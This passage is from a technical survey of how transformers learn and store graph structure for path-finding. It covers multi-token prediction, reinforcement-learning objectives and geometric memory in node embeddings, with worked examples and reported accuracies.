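Zhong and colleagues analyse this in the simplified transformer with one extra component, a transfer matrix W^T that converts scores for the next node into scores for the following one. If the current node is i and the target is j, the second-step logit of node k′ is

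logit₂(k′) = Σ_d [W^M(i,d) + W^V(j,d)] W^T(d,k′).

The bracketed term is the ordinary next-node logit for d. If W^T were the adjacency matrix A, a high logit for d would raise the second-step logits of exactly the nodes that d has an edge to.

Let E(i,j,k′) be the expected number of times that k′ comes two steps after i on the way to j, under the model's probabilities, minus the actual number in the training set. The gradients of the second loss are then

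∂L₂/∂W^T(d,k′) = Σ_(i,j) E(i,j,k′) [W^M(i,d) + W^V(j,d)]

∂L₂/∂W^V(j,k) = Σ_(i,k′) E(i,j,k′) W^T(k,k′),

and the gradient of W^M(i,k) looks like the second one, with a sum over targets j instead of current nodes i.

The first formula explains why W^T should come to resemble A. Suppose a training path runs i→d→k′ and the model already favours d as the next node. As long as the model underestimates k′, gradient descent raises W^T(d,k′), the weight for a real edge. The second formula describes the effect on reachability. For every node k with an edge to k′, once W^T(k,k′) is large, underestimating k′ raises W^V(j,k), even if no training path to j passes through k.

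The three matrices have to learn in a certain order. If they all start at zero, every gradient of the second loss is also zero, because each gradient is multiplied by other weights. The next-node loss has to train W^M and W^V before W^T receives any gradient, and only then can W^T influence the other two.

### A new reachable pair and a false edge

The four-node chain 1→2→3→4 is too simple to show the effect because each node has at most one predecessor, and a path that reaches a node in two steps has already visited that predecessor. A larger graph adds a second route, 6→5→3, and a dead end, 6→7. The training data are the six one-edge sequences and "1 4 1 2 3 4", with W^T fixed to A.

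For the prompt "6 4", a pair of degree 2, the model must choose between nodes 5 and 7. The next-node loss can't separate them, for the same reason as at the earlier dead end.

The second loss includes one prediction in which the current node is 1, the target is 4 and the right answer is 3. Nodes 2 and 5 both have an edge to node 3. The table gives some of the gradients when W^M and W^V are zero, ignoring the line break. Gradient descent raises the entries with negative gradients.

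| Entry | Meaning | Next-node loss | Second-step loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W^V(4,3) | observed reachable pair | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1.14 |
| W^V(4,5) | reachable, unobserved | +0.57 | −0.71 | −0.14 |
| W^V(4,7) | unreachable | +0.57 | 0 | +0.57 |
| W^M(1,2) | true edge | −1.71 | −0.86 | −2.57 |
| W^M(1,5) | non-edge | +0.29 | −0.86 | −0.57 |

W^V(4,5) now rises and W^V(4,7) falls, so the model prefers node 5 to the dead end, although no training path to node 4 goes through node 5. (After a single step at a learning rate of 1, an illegal jump from node 6 straight to node 4 still has a higher logit than either.)

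The same prediction also raises W^M(1,5), although the graph has no edge from 1 to 5. The second loss depends only on the node two steps later, and a move from 1 to 5 would also have led to node 3. Zhong and colleagues consider such false edges hard to avoid, since W^M and W^V contribute to the same sum. The next-node loss counteracts this increase because it penalises any probability that the model gives to node 5 at node 1.

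### The edge gap of the transfer matrix

Zhong and colleagues tested this with the same kind of random graph, training paths and one-layer model as in *ALPINE*, using 100 nodes and an edge probability of 0.1. The training set again contained every edge, but only 10% of the reachable source-target pairs. They kept the other 90% for testing.

In a standard transformer, W^T acts on embedding coordinates, so the readout is W_t W^T W_o. Its average entry was 0.82 for true edges and −0.01 for non-edges, an edge gap of 0.83.

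They then tried next-token injection, which adds the embedding of the true next node, multiplied by a learned number, to the vector that enters the transfer layer. Without injection, W^T learns from the model's own predictions of the next node, and wrong predictions put wrong entries into W^T. With injection, the averages were 4.01 and −0.05, and the gap rose to 4.06.

A gap also grows when all entries get larger, so this result doesn't mean that injection made the edges five times easier to identify. It is also less surprising than the first result, because a matrix that receives the embedding of node d and has to predict the node after d is being trained directly as a table of edges.

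The model doesn't use this table when it writes a path, because its next-node predictions bypass the transfer layer. W^T can only affect those predictions through the changes it caused in the other weights during training. W^T is therefore a readable adjacency matrix that plays no direct part in the model's behaviour.

### What the second loss leaves in W^M and W^V

To see the effect on the other weights, Zhong and colleagues trained the simplified transformer on a 100-node graph, once with W^T fixed to the true adjacency matrix and once with W^T learned. They averaged the entries by type:

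| Matrix | Type of entry | W^T fixed | W^T learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| W^M | true edges | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| W^M | theoretically learnable | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| W^M | other entries | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| W^V | observed reachable pairs | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| W^V | theoretically learnable | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| W^V | other entries | −0.01 | −1.21 |

"Theoretically learnable" entries are those that only the second loss would raise, like W^M(1,5) and W^V(4,5) in the example. In W^M they are false edges, and in W^V they are true but unobserved reachable pairs. With W^T fixed, the false edges have about 8% of the weight of true edges, while the unobserved pairs have more than half the weight of observed ones. The second loss therefore improves W^V much more than it harms W^M, at least on average.

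The run with W^T fixed tests only half of the theory. Zhong and colleagues supplied the whole graph in W^T, and training with the second loss then copied some of the graph's structure into W^M and W^V. This confirms what happens if W^T is correct, but a real model has to learn W^T from imperfect predictions.

The run with W^T learned fills that gap, and the order of the averages stays the same. Some high entries in W^V, however, belong to reachable pairs outside the learnable group, which the theory didn't predict. All the unobserved reachable pairs together averaged 0.31, against −1.21 for unreachable ones (in this run, the last row of the table contains only unreachable pairs). Zhong and colleagues explain this by errors in W^T. Training paths often differ only by an extra node in the middle, so W^T learns some links that skip a node. These links aren't edges, but they can carry reachability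 back over more than one step.

We can't attribute all of that difference to the second loss, because there is no matching table for a model trained only to predict the next node. Researchers disagree about whether such models also separate unobserved reachable pairs from unreachable ones.

Column shifts also remain possible, since they affect neither loss. But the second loss removes most of the freedom to shift rows, because adding a constant to row i of W^M adds that constant times the column sums of W^T to the second-step logits. This changes the probabilities unless all those column sums are equal.

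### Accuracy by degree

If the second loss improves W^V, the gains should appear on test pairs of higher degree. The table gives average accuracies in percent for the standard 100-node models. In the last three rows, the transfer layer is a linear map or a small transformer. The last column covers all test paths together.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
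| One token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Two tokens, separate output layers | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 | 88.7 |
| Two tokens, injection, linear | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 | 91.7 |
| Two tokens, injection, 1 layer | 96.4 | 88.9 | 71.3 | 43.5 | 92.7 |
| Two tokens, injection, 6 layers | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 | 92.1 |

The second row is a design from Meta that gives each future position its own output layer. Zhong and colleagues regard it as mathematically equivalent to their own basic design. Accuracy with Meta's design rises at degrees 2 and 3 and falls slightly at degrees 0 and 1, as one would expect from better reachability and a few false edges. Overall accuracy drops because most test pairs have low degree. The versions with injection improve at every degree. Making the main model deeper or adding heads helped only slightly.

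The gain at degree 3 is larger than the basic theory can explain. If W^T equals A, the second loss extends observed reachability by one edge, which is enough to find the first move for a degree-2 pair but not for a degree-3 pair. A correct first move made by chance turns a degree-3 problem into a degree-2 problem, but by a rough calculation this would raise accuracy only from 30.8% to about 35%. The links in W^T that skip nodes may account for the rest of the gain.

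On larger graphs, the advantage can reverse. These are accuracies on degree-2 pairs:

| Nodes | Embedding size | One token | Two tokens | Two tokens, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| 200 | 120 | 60.9 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| 300 | 120 | 56.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |
| 300 | 320 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the two losses conflict when there are more nodes than the embeddings can handle. Nodes already outnumber embedding dimensions at 200 nodes, where two-token training still helps, so that can't alone explain the conflict. The one-token model gained nothing from the wider embeddings, so its errors on degree-2 pairs apparently come from what the next-node loss leaves out rather than from too few dimensions.

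On Blocksworld, every training set contained all one-edge paths, plus between 100 and 500 paths of each length from 2 to 6. The one-token model scored 45.6% with the smallest set and 77.9% with the largest. Two-token training with injection and a six-layer transfer layer scored 52.8% and 85.7%. Meta's version did worse than the one-token model at every size. Injection with a linear transfer layer, the design closest to the theory, clearly beat the one-token model only with the largest set. Zhong and colleagues report no weight readouts for Blocksworld, so we don't know whether the weaker versions failed to improve W^V there or put too many false edges into W^M.

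### False edges in behaviour

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined the false edges more closely in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* by training a small linear model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. With next-token training, the single-step matrix contained only the observed moves. With two-token training, it also had raised entries for A→D and B→C, because C and D both lead to E.

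They then trained six-layer models on a 100-node random graph to predict up to four tokens ahead, and measured the probability of illegal moves to a node that shares a future with a legal next node. The average probability of such a shortcut rose from 0.000027 with one-token training to 0.000104 with four-token training. Each shortcut is still very unlikely, but the total probability of legal moves fell from 0.995 to 0.985, and a path is valid only if all its moves are legal.

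On a new graph, with half of the reachable pairs used for training, the success rate fell from 91.8% with one-token training to 87.7% with four-token training, while the share of paths broken by a missing edge rose from 6.0% to 9.0%. Two-token training succeeded about as often as one-token training (92.0%) but also produced slightly more broken paths. These larger models write each step as the difference between two node numbers, so they have no token-by-token table to compare with the graph. The raised entries come from the five-state model instead.

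### The same objective with the graph in the prompt

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2025 analysis by Zhong and colleagues as largely qualitative, lacking a formal comparison with next-token training, and limited to a model with a shared output layer. Their own proof covers a different setting, in which each prompt lists the edges of a new graph. Two paths branch from one start node, and the model must find the one that leads to the given end node.

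In a simplified two-layer model, the second-step loss trains the first attention layer directly, because the token to predict is the end node, which always sits just before the last token of the prompt. The second layer can then learn to find the edge that ends at that node. In the proof, the second layer's weights grow towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which matches every node with itself and contains no edges of any particular graph. Next-token training moves the first layer's weights in the wrong direction. With five-node paths and 500,000 training examples, standard transformers trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy, while those trained to predict one stayed at 50%, the level of guessing. Two-token training can therefore improve path-finding without storing a graph in the weights, so better accuracy alone is not evidence of a better adjacency matrix.

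### Edge frequency after supervised training

Wang and colleagues begin with a model trained on fixed paths, a method they call supervised fine-tuning. For Blocksworld, they sampled 50,000 paths between random pairs of the 73 arrangements and computed the adjacency readout from *ALPINE*. As mentioned earlier, some rare edges had only weak weights in this experiment, although every edge occurred at least once in the training data. The optimal probabilities follow the frequencies of the recorded moves, so a rare edge can have a weak weight in the readout even if the model fits its data perfectly.

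### Policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model is given a source and a target, writes a path, and receives a reward. Policy gradient, the basis of the methods most used for language models, multiplies the ordinary next-token loss of each generated path by its reward. If valid paths receive a reward of 1 and all others 0, then by Theorem 4.1 this equals supervised training on the valid paths the model just generated. The gradient rules for W^M and W^V therefore still apply, but the model now generates its own training set, which can include paths missing from the original data.

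In Theorem 4.2, the logits for each pair of current node and target are free parameters. If a move can't be part of a valid route, its logit has a positive gradient whenever that pair comes up in a valid path, so the logit keeps falling.

Policy gradient can also make the model lose valid moves. Suppose two exits are valid and equally likely, and six of ten generated paths take the left one. The update raises the left exit's logit, so the next batch will probably favor the left exit too. The update is zero on average, so it does not move the probabilities back towards equality. By Theorem 4.3, once the model makes only valid moves, the expected distance between its probabilities and an even split never shrinks. In experiments on a 100-node graph, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model eventually produced only one path for each pair of nodes, and test accuracy eventually fell.

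A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. According to Theorem 4.4, the final probability of any move that the model still makes is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(p/λ),

where p is the chance that the move leads to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty. If two moves always succeed, their ratio stays what it was after supervised training. The penalty thus preserves alternative routes, but it also preserves the imbalance between common and rare edges.

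Even so, the Blocksworld readout showed the edges more completely after policy gradient than before it. This is consistent with the loss of diversity, because a model can stop using an edge on the way to one target and keep using it for another, while W^M has only one entry for both. The theorems assume separate logits for every pair, so they don't cover this sharing.

### Q-learning under two rewards

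Q-learning trains each logit to equal the reward for the move plus the highest logit available at the next node. Wang and colleagues compared two rewards. The outcome reward gives 1 for reaching the target by a valid path. The process reward gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for every move that isn't an edge.

With the outcome reward, the logits no longer encode the graph. The value of moving to node k is the best logit at k, whether or not the current node has an edge to k. At any stable point, all logits for a given target are equal, except those for moving to the target itself (Theorem 5.1). In the experiments, accuracy fell to almost zero.

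With the process reward, Theorem 5.2 gives exact limits. If the current node is i and the target is j, the logit of node k converges to A(i,k) + R(j,k) − 1. It is 1 for a useful edge, 0 if only one of the two conditions holds, and −1 if neither does. For the simplified transformer, Theorem 5.3 gives the matrices themselves:

W^M(i,k) = A(i,k) − 1 + c_k

W^V(j,k) = R(j,k) − c_k.

The constants c_k can take any value and are the column shifts from the previous section, derived here from a different loss. Within a column of W^M, the entry for every edge is exactly 1 higher than the entry for every non-edge, regardless of how often training paths cross that edge. Under cross-entropy, the gaps depend on this frequency and keep growing.

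Here R is the complete reachability matrix, including pairs that the model could infer only by joining separate paths. On the chain, the move from 3 to 4 first gets a value of 1 for target 4. The next update at node 2 copies this value to the move from 2 to 3, even if no single path has contained both moves. With the dead end 2→5 added, next-node training left nodes 3, 4 and 5 tied at node 2 when the target was 4. With Q-learning, the logits converge to 1 for node 3 and 0 for every other node. A model that always takes the highest logit therefore chooses node 3, but one that samples with ordinary softmax would choose it only about 40% of the time.

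These guarantees hold only if the model keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, including illegal moves. The process reward identifies each illegal move, so over training it supplies every entry of the adjacency matrix, whereas supervised paths show only true edges.

The measurements agree with the theory, but they are limited. On Blocksworld, the readout contained nearly all of the edges after Q-learning, more than after policy gradient. Wang and colleagues show this only in plots, don't report an edge gap, and don't compare against a model given extra supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The proof of Theorem 5.3 assumes a graph without cycles, but the Blocksworld graph has cycles because every move can be undone.

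One plot shows logits on the random graph for one current node and 21 targets in a model with fixed attention. The logits of the valid next nodes rose to the top of each row and moved closer together. This supports the predicted sum of A and R, but not the split between W^M and W^V. Test accuracy was clearly higher with the process reward than with policy gradient.

Attention may explain part of the sharper readout. In the random-graph models, over 95% of attention was on the target by the end of Q-learning, but under supervised training that share peaked early and then declined. If the current node attends to itself, some information about its edges passes through the value matrix, and W^M′ does not capture it. The readout can therefore improve because the model fits the formula better, even if it stores no more edges.

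### Matching a change in weights with a change in routes

In *ALPINE*, the readouts were consistent with the errors, but a model that stored the endings of its training paths could have made the same errors. Changing the objective is a stricter test. The one-token and two-token models can train on the same sequences, so if they only stored path endings, there would be no reason to expect them to differ. If two-token training were just a better method in general, it might be expected to help at every degree. The gradient analysis predicted more specific changes, with higher entries for certain unobserved pairs in W^V and a few false edges in W^M. Zhong and colleagues found both, along with a gain at degrees 2 and 3 and, in the plainest version, a small loss at degrees 0 and 1.

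The matching weights and accuracies still come from different models. The averages for W^M and W^V come from the simplified transformer, and the accuracies from standard ones. In the reinforcement learning paper, the adjacency readouts come from Blocksworld, where every pair was in the training set, and the test accuracies from random graphs. Changing the objective also changes the embeddings, attention and other weights, so a better route can't be attributed to one matrix. Computing W^V′ for the standard transformers whose accuracy Zhong and colleagues measured would provide both measurements for the same models. If the second loss works as they propose, the graphs on which it raises the unobserved reachable entries most should also show the largest gains at degree 2.

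## Models that store the graph in their node embeddings

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the arrangement of a model's embeddings can hold the graph by itself. There may therefore be no table of edges in the matrices between the embeddings and the output, where every readout so far has searched for one. They first posted this work in 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

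Write f(u)[v] for the logit that a model gives to node v after reading node u. In their simplest forms, the two kinds of storage are:

Lookup table: f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Geometric memory: f(u)[v] = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

In a lookup table, the embeddings are arbitrary keys and W contains the edges. Geometric memory has no W, so two nodes can get a high score only if their vectors point in similar directions. If A is the adjacency matrix and P is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, the lookup table corresponds to A = PWPᵀ and geometric memory to A ≈ PPᵀ. The embeddings in geometric memory are therefore an approximate factorisation of A.

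A lookup table and geometric memory differ most for nodes that share no edge. A lookup table gives all such pairs a score near zero, whether they are two steps apart or twenty. Geometric memory can't score pairs as independently. If the vectors of nodes 1 and 2 are within 45° of each other, and so are those of nodes 2 and 3, then nodes 1 and 3 are at most 90° apart, even if no training example contains both. In a plain-language summary, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare geometric memory to an atlas that places each country near its neighbours. Geometric memory is less precise than a lookup table, because the factorisation recovers individual edges only approximately.

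The simple formula also gives u→v and v→u the same score, so it can't store a one-way edge. A model needs an inner layer or separate output vectors to store one.

### A ring of six nodes

A ring of six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, shows how embeddings can turn edges into distances. Each node has an edge to the node on either side. An eigenvector of A assigns every node a number so that the sum of its neighbours' numbers equals its own number times a constant, the eigenvalue. Giving every node the same number works, with eigenvalue 2, but doesn't tell the nodes apart.

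The next eigenvector varies from node to node. For a ring of N nodes, *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (2026) gives its value at node k as cos(2π(k + k₀)/N), where k₀ can be any number. With N = 6 and k₀ = 0, the values are 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½. The values at node 0's neighbours sum to ½ + ½ = 1, and those at node 1's neighbours sum to 1 − ½ = ½. Each sum equals the node's own value, so the eigenvalue is 1. A second copy of the eigenvector, shifted by a quarter turn, gives each node a second coordinate. The six nodes then sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, in the same order as around the ring.

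The adjacency matrix is a weighted sum of patterns like this one. The table shows how much each pattern contributes to A(u,v), depending on how far apart u and v are.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Same node | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all nodes equal | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| hexagon | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| twice around the circle | −1 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
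| alternating signs | −2 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| sum (A) | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the hexagon's contribution falls steadily with distance. In the full sum, the other patterns cancel this decline, so two nodes on opposite sides of the ring look no further apart than two nodes with one node between them. A model that keeps only the hexagon records the edges less exactly, but makes distances easier to read.

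Leading eigenvectors, those with the highest eigenvalues, carry this kind of long-range information in other graphs too. If walks on the ring may also stay put at any step, every eigenvalue increases by 1. Counting five-step walks then raises each result to the fifth power, which gives 243, 32, 0 and −1 for the four patterns. The equal pattern contributes the same amount to every pair of nodes, so the hexagon accounts for almost all the variation in the number of walks between nodes.

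When nodes have different numbers of neighbours, Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the eigenvectors of A − D, the negative of the graph Laplacian, where D is the diagonal matrix of neighbour counts. On a ring, A − D has the same eigenvectors as A.

### Why neighbours sometimes sit far apart

The hexagon stores edges imperfectly because every node scores highest with itself, which the loss penalises if the training data contains no edge from a node to itself. The alternating pattern can correct this. Each node gets a third coordinate of +1 or −1, alternating around the ring, and an inner layer gives that coordinate a negative weight. The scores for nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps apart become 0, 1.5, −1.5 and 0, so neighbours score highest.

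In the embeddings, however, the third coordinate pushes neighbours apart and pulls nodes two steps apart together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw this zigzag pattern in models with inner layers and in models with separate input and output vectors. It usually disappeared when they also trained the models on an edge from each node to itself, which removes the need for the correction. They still count a zigzag as geometric memory because the embeddings contain the graph in factorised form, but an experimenter who looks only for neighbours with similar vectors would miss it.

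### The path-star task

To test whether a trained model can use such an arrangement, Noroozizadeh and colleagues chose a task that a model relying on a lookup table should fail. The task, mentioned in the first section, is to find a route on a memorised path-star graph, in which arms of equal length meet only at the root.

The training data contains single-edge examples, which together cover the whole graph, and path examples. In a path example, the prompt is the leaf at the end of an arm followed by a few "pause" tokens, which are dummy tokens that give the model extra computation before it answers. The answer is the full path from the root to that leaf. Path examples cover 75% of the leaves and the rest are held out for testing, so the model has seen every edge of a test arm but never the full path.

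The main model is a transformer with 12 layers and an embedding size of 384 (784 for the graph with the longest arms). It uses the same vectors for input and output.

The first step away from the root is the hard part. Suppose an arm runs root→a→b→c→leaf. A model using a lookup table must start from the leaf and look up c, then b, then a before it writes anything. Twelve layers are enough to chain these three lookups in principle, but the chain is hard to learn because the loss depends only on the final answer. A model that has learned two of the lookups still has to guess a, so its loss is no lower than that of a model that has learned none. Gradient descent therefore has little to guide it, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the search to grow exponentially with the number of lookups.

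The rest of the path does little to help the model learn which arm to choose. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so once a is visible it can predict b as the next node along the arm. When the graph is in the prompt, models learn this easy rule first and then pick an arm at random.

The argument that lookups are hard to chain is not a proof. Existing theorems typically show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which doesn't imply that the function for one fixed graph is hard to learn. The argument has some experimental support, because a transformer with frozen embeddings failed the task.

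### One comparison instead of many lookups

For embeddings that follow the leading eigenvectors, the first step from the root towards a leaf is easy to choose. In a graph with three arms, each with two nodes after the root, the first two non-constant eigenvectors of A − D place the root at the centre and the arms 120° apart. The first node on each arm is 0.59 from the centre and the leaf is 0.95 from it. The dot product of a leaf with the first node on its own arm is 0.56, and with the first node on either other arm it is −0.28. However long the arms are, the model can choose the first step with a single comparison, by finding the neighbour of the root that has the largest dot product with the leaf.

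A 384-dimensional embedding can't spread the directions of 10,000 arms so evenly, but it doesn't have to, because two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.05.

The trained models had an arrangement of this kind. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the leaf of each arm with the first node of every arm and found that each leaf lay closest to the first node on its own arm, including on arms where the model had never practised path-finding.

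### Accuracy on unseen paths

On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models wrote as many as 100% of the unseen paths correctly. They did so with arms of 6 to 10 nodes, counting the root. (The stated maximum matches 10,000 arms of length 6. By the same count, the 10,000 arms of length 10 in their list of settings would make 90,001 nodes.)

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then trained only on the first step and the edges, removing the loss on the rest of each path. The best models again reached 100%, while guessing among 10,000 arms would succeed 0.01% of the time. They describe the less successful runs as "highly non-trivial" and plot accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to see that results are far above chance but hard to tell, say, 60% from 90%.

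The models didn't succeed by learning the path backwards from the leaf, using the later nodes to learn the earlier ones. In the first-step experiment, they learned the first step without any loss on later nodes, and when they trained on full paths, they didn't learn the nodes in reverse order.

Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention, gave similar results, so the success doesn't depend on attention heads that look up one node after another.

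A path-star graph requires only one decision, which arm to take from the root, because the arms don't branch. In the harder tree-star graph, every node below the root except the leaves has two children. Noroozizadeh and colleagues held out either individual leaves or entire branches starting at the root from the path examples used in training. Test paths could share their first part with training paths only when individual leaves were held out. Transformers beat chance in both cases but did much worse when entire branches were held out. Embeddings that only identify the right branch aren't enough in a tree-star graph, because the model has to choose correctly at every level.

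Training on both directions of each edge was essential for the large path-star graphs. With forward edges alone, models did poorly at writing paths in either direction. With backward edges alone, they could often write the path from leaf to root, which requires only one lookup per node, but not from root to leaf. Training on one direction may disrupt the arrangement of the embeddings, or it may leave the arrangement intact but prevent the model from using it. On tiny graphs, the embeddings did show structure after training on only one direction.

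Edge direction may also help explain the contrast with *ALPINE*, whose models seemed unable to join path segments. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the cause was training only on paths. However, *ALPINE*'s training sets included each edge separately, as a one-edge path. They did not include the random graphs' edges in reverse, because those graphs have no cycles.

### Structure from edges alone

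Path examples might teach a model to arrange its embeddings by arm, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained on the edges alone. The diagonal line between leaves and first nodes persisted in the transformer and was much stronger in Mamba. No training example in these runs was longer than two nodes, so training did not directly reward the models for placing the two ends of an arm together.

They also trained the edge-trained models a second time, on the path task. Accuracy on unseen paths rose to a high peak but usually collapsed soon afterwards. Choosing the peak in hindsight inflates the accuracy, but that alone couldn't raise it from 0.01% to a high value. The second round also changes the embeddings, so the plots made before it are stronger evidence of structure after the first round than this accuracy is.

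The same thing happened on four tiny graphs: a path-star with four arms, a 4×4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes, and an irregular graph in two pieces. One-layer models were trained on each graph's edges until they gave every node's neighbours the highest probabilities. In the transformer trained on the ring, the similarity between two nodes' vectors fell gradually with distance and was lowest for nodes on opposite sides, whereas an adjacency matrix records only whether two nodes share an edge.

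In 2024, Khona and colleagues found that transformers trained on paths through graphs without cycles chose each step using the distances between node embeddings. The graphs had at most 200 nodes, and the test paths overlapped with the training paths, so some of the transformers' success could have come from joining path segments seen in training.

### Four tests and how each can mislead

A model's embeddings can be structured but reflect only immediate neighbours. In the ring of six, for example, node k could have a 1 in coordinates k and k + 1 (wrapping around at the end) and a 0 elsewhere. Each node would then share a 1 with each of its neighbours and with no other node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this a local geometry, as opposed to a global one like the hexagon. They use four tests to distinguish arbitrary, local and global arrangements.

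The simplest check for global structure is a three-dimensional plot of the embeddings. It shows rings, clusters and zigzags, but it can give a false positive, because reducing the vectors to three dimensions may itself add global structure. A heatmap of cosine similarities avoids this reduction. If similarity falls gradually with distance in the graph, the arrangement is global. A heatmap that shows only the edges is harder to interpret and can be a false negative.

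The local arrangement of the ring illustrates both problems. Its heatmap shows only the edges. But after we subtract the average vector, its two strongest directions are exactly those of the hexagon, so a two-dimensional plot of them shows a perfect ring. Calling this arrangement local or global is therefore partly a matter of definition. The vectors contain the distances, but a model has to pick out the right directions to use them.

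The third test measures how much of the embeddings lies along each eigenvector of the graph, relative to the leading one that isn't constant:

| Embeddings of the ring | Cosine at 1, 2 and 3 steps | Hexagon | Twice around | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, many dimensions | about 0, 0, 0 | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| local | ½, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| hexagon | ½, −½, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

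This separates all three cases. Noroozizadeh and colleagues name no specific false result for it, but zigzags make it harder to interpret. A model that uses this alternating pattern to lower each node's score with itself will have a large last value, which might be mistaken for a sign of random embeddings.

The geometric margin tests whether the embeddings can identify each node's neighbours without a lookup table. It applies to a small network with one matrix between the embeddings and the output. Noroozizadeh and colleagues keep only the part of this matrix that scales or flips each main direction of the embeddings, and delete the part that links different directions. For each node, they then subtract the score of its highest-scoring non-neighbour from that of its lowest-scoring neighbour. The margin is the smallest of these differences. If it is positive, the modified network still scores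 every node's neighbours above its non-neighbours.

On a small ring, one training set-up gave a margin of 7.87 and another gave −0.75. In the second case, the heatmap also showed nearly orthogonal embeddings, as one would expect from a lookup table. A negative margin alone wouldn't prove that the model had learned a lookup table, because other amounts of stretching might have recovered the edges.

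### A ring that did not show up

Reddy and colleagues also trained models to memorise rings, and reported almost no relation between distances in the graph and distances between vectors. They found this at the final layer and at the input embeddings, where the rank correlation was 0.06 for the ring and 0.03 for the chain. Both correlations stayed near zero when the models were trained on eight-node walks instead of single steps.

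The ring's result may be partly due to the measure. The ring's 60 nodes had one-way edges, so the node just behind another was 59 steps away along the edges, although the two are side by side on a circle. If the correlation includes both orders of each pair, embeddings that formed a perfect circle would score exactly 0.

That can't explain the chain, where one-way distances agree with positions along a line. On both graphs, neighbours were also about as far apart as non-neighbours. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-way edges, both graphs still ranked well below small-world graphs. So at least on chains, these models appear to have memorised the edges without arranging the nodes by distance.

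### Neighbours listed in a node's own vector

The embeddings can also store a graph without representing distances. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) studies facts such as "the mother of x is y", with N people and R relations. Each relation maps every person to exactly one person, so we can see the facts as a graph in which every node has R outgoing edges, each with a different label.

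In their construction, a person's vector consists of R blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the right answer. The feed-forward layer receives the vector and the name of the relation, and lets only the matching block through; it stores no facts. Each node's embedding in effect contains that node's row of the adjacency matrix as a list.

An embedding size of 6R log N + 1 is provably enough, and in experiments the size that trained models needed grew in the same way. The trained embeddings were approximately sums of one vector per relation. These models have about as many parameters in total as a lookup table, but most of the parameters are now in the embeddings.

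A model can answer a question about one edge directly from such a list. To answer a k-step question the same way, the vector would have to list every node reachable by k labelled edges, so its size would grow roughly as Rᵏ. Eigenvector embeddings avoid this growth by giving approximate answers instead of exact ones.

### Shortest paths when the graph is in the prompt

Eigenvectors also appear in models that can't have stored the graph in their weights. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Each prompt listed a graph's edges, and none of the test graphs appeared in training. They also shuffled the node labels, so no token had a fixed place in any graph. With about one million training examples, the two-layer models reached 99.42% accuracy. One-layer models could not learn the task.

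In these prompts, a marker token follows each edge. Cohen and colleagues compared the first layer's output vectors at these markers with the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node and two nodes are joined if their edges share an endpoint. For example, the chain 1–2–3–4 becomes a chain of its three edges.

Each pair of edges has two distances, one computed from the model's vectors and one from the leading eigenvectors of the line graph. For models with 1, 2 and 4 attention heads, the cosine similarity between the two sets of distances was 0.928, 0.907 and 0.909, using four eigenvectors and four dimensions of the model's vectors. With 8 heads it was 0.826, using seven eigenvectors and 20 dimensions. These are the best values from a grid of possible dimensions, so they somewhat overstate the similarity. For the 4-head model, the correlation between the raw distances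 was 0.92.

Some heads in the second layer attended to edges containing the current node, and others to edges containing the target. This suggested an algorithm that repeatedly moves from the current node along the edge closest to any edge containing the target. The algorithm solved 99.32% of the test set when run directly on the eigenvectors, without a neural network.

That is close to the models' own accuracy, but Cohen and colleagues tuned the algorithm to reach it. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and for the others they increased the number until the algorithm worked. A similar score also doesn't show that the models compute the same thing as the algorithm. Seeing both fail on the same graphs would be better evidence.

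The theory did make one successful prediction. A graph with ten nodes can have up to 45 edges, so the models should need more than 45 dimensions to represent all the eigenvectors. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task, but models with 32 did not. When Cohen and colleagues limited the graphs to 25 edges, 32 dimensions were enough.

The model recomputes these vectors for each prompt, so a spectral pattern in its activations is not evidence that its parameters store a graph.

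### When a model mixes both kinds of storage

Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their path-finding results come from purely symbolic tasks on two related kinds of graph, with small to mid-sized models trained from scratch. They don't know whether the results extend to other graphs or to natural language, where a name may span several tokens and writers can state the same relationship in many ways.

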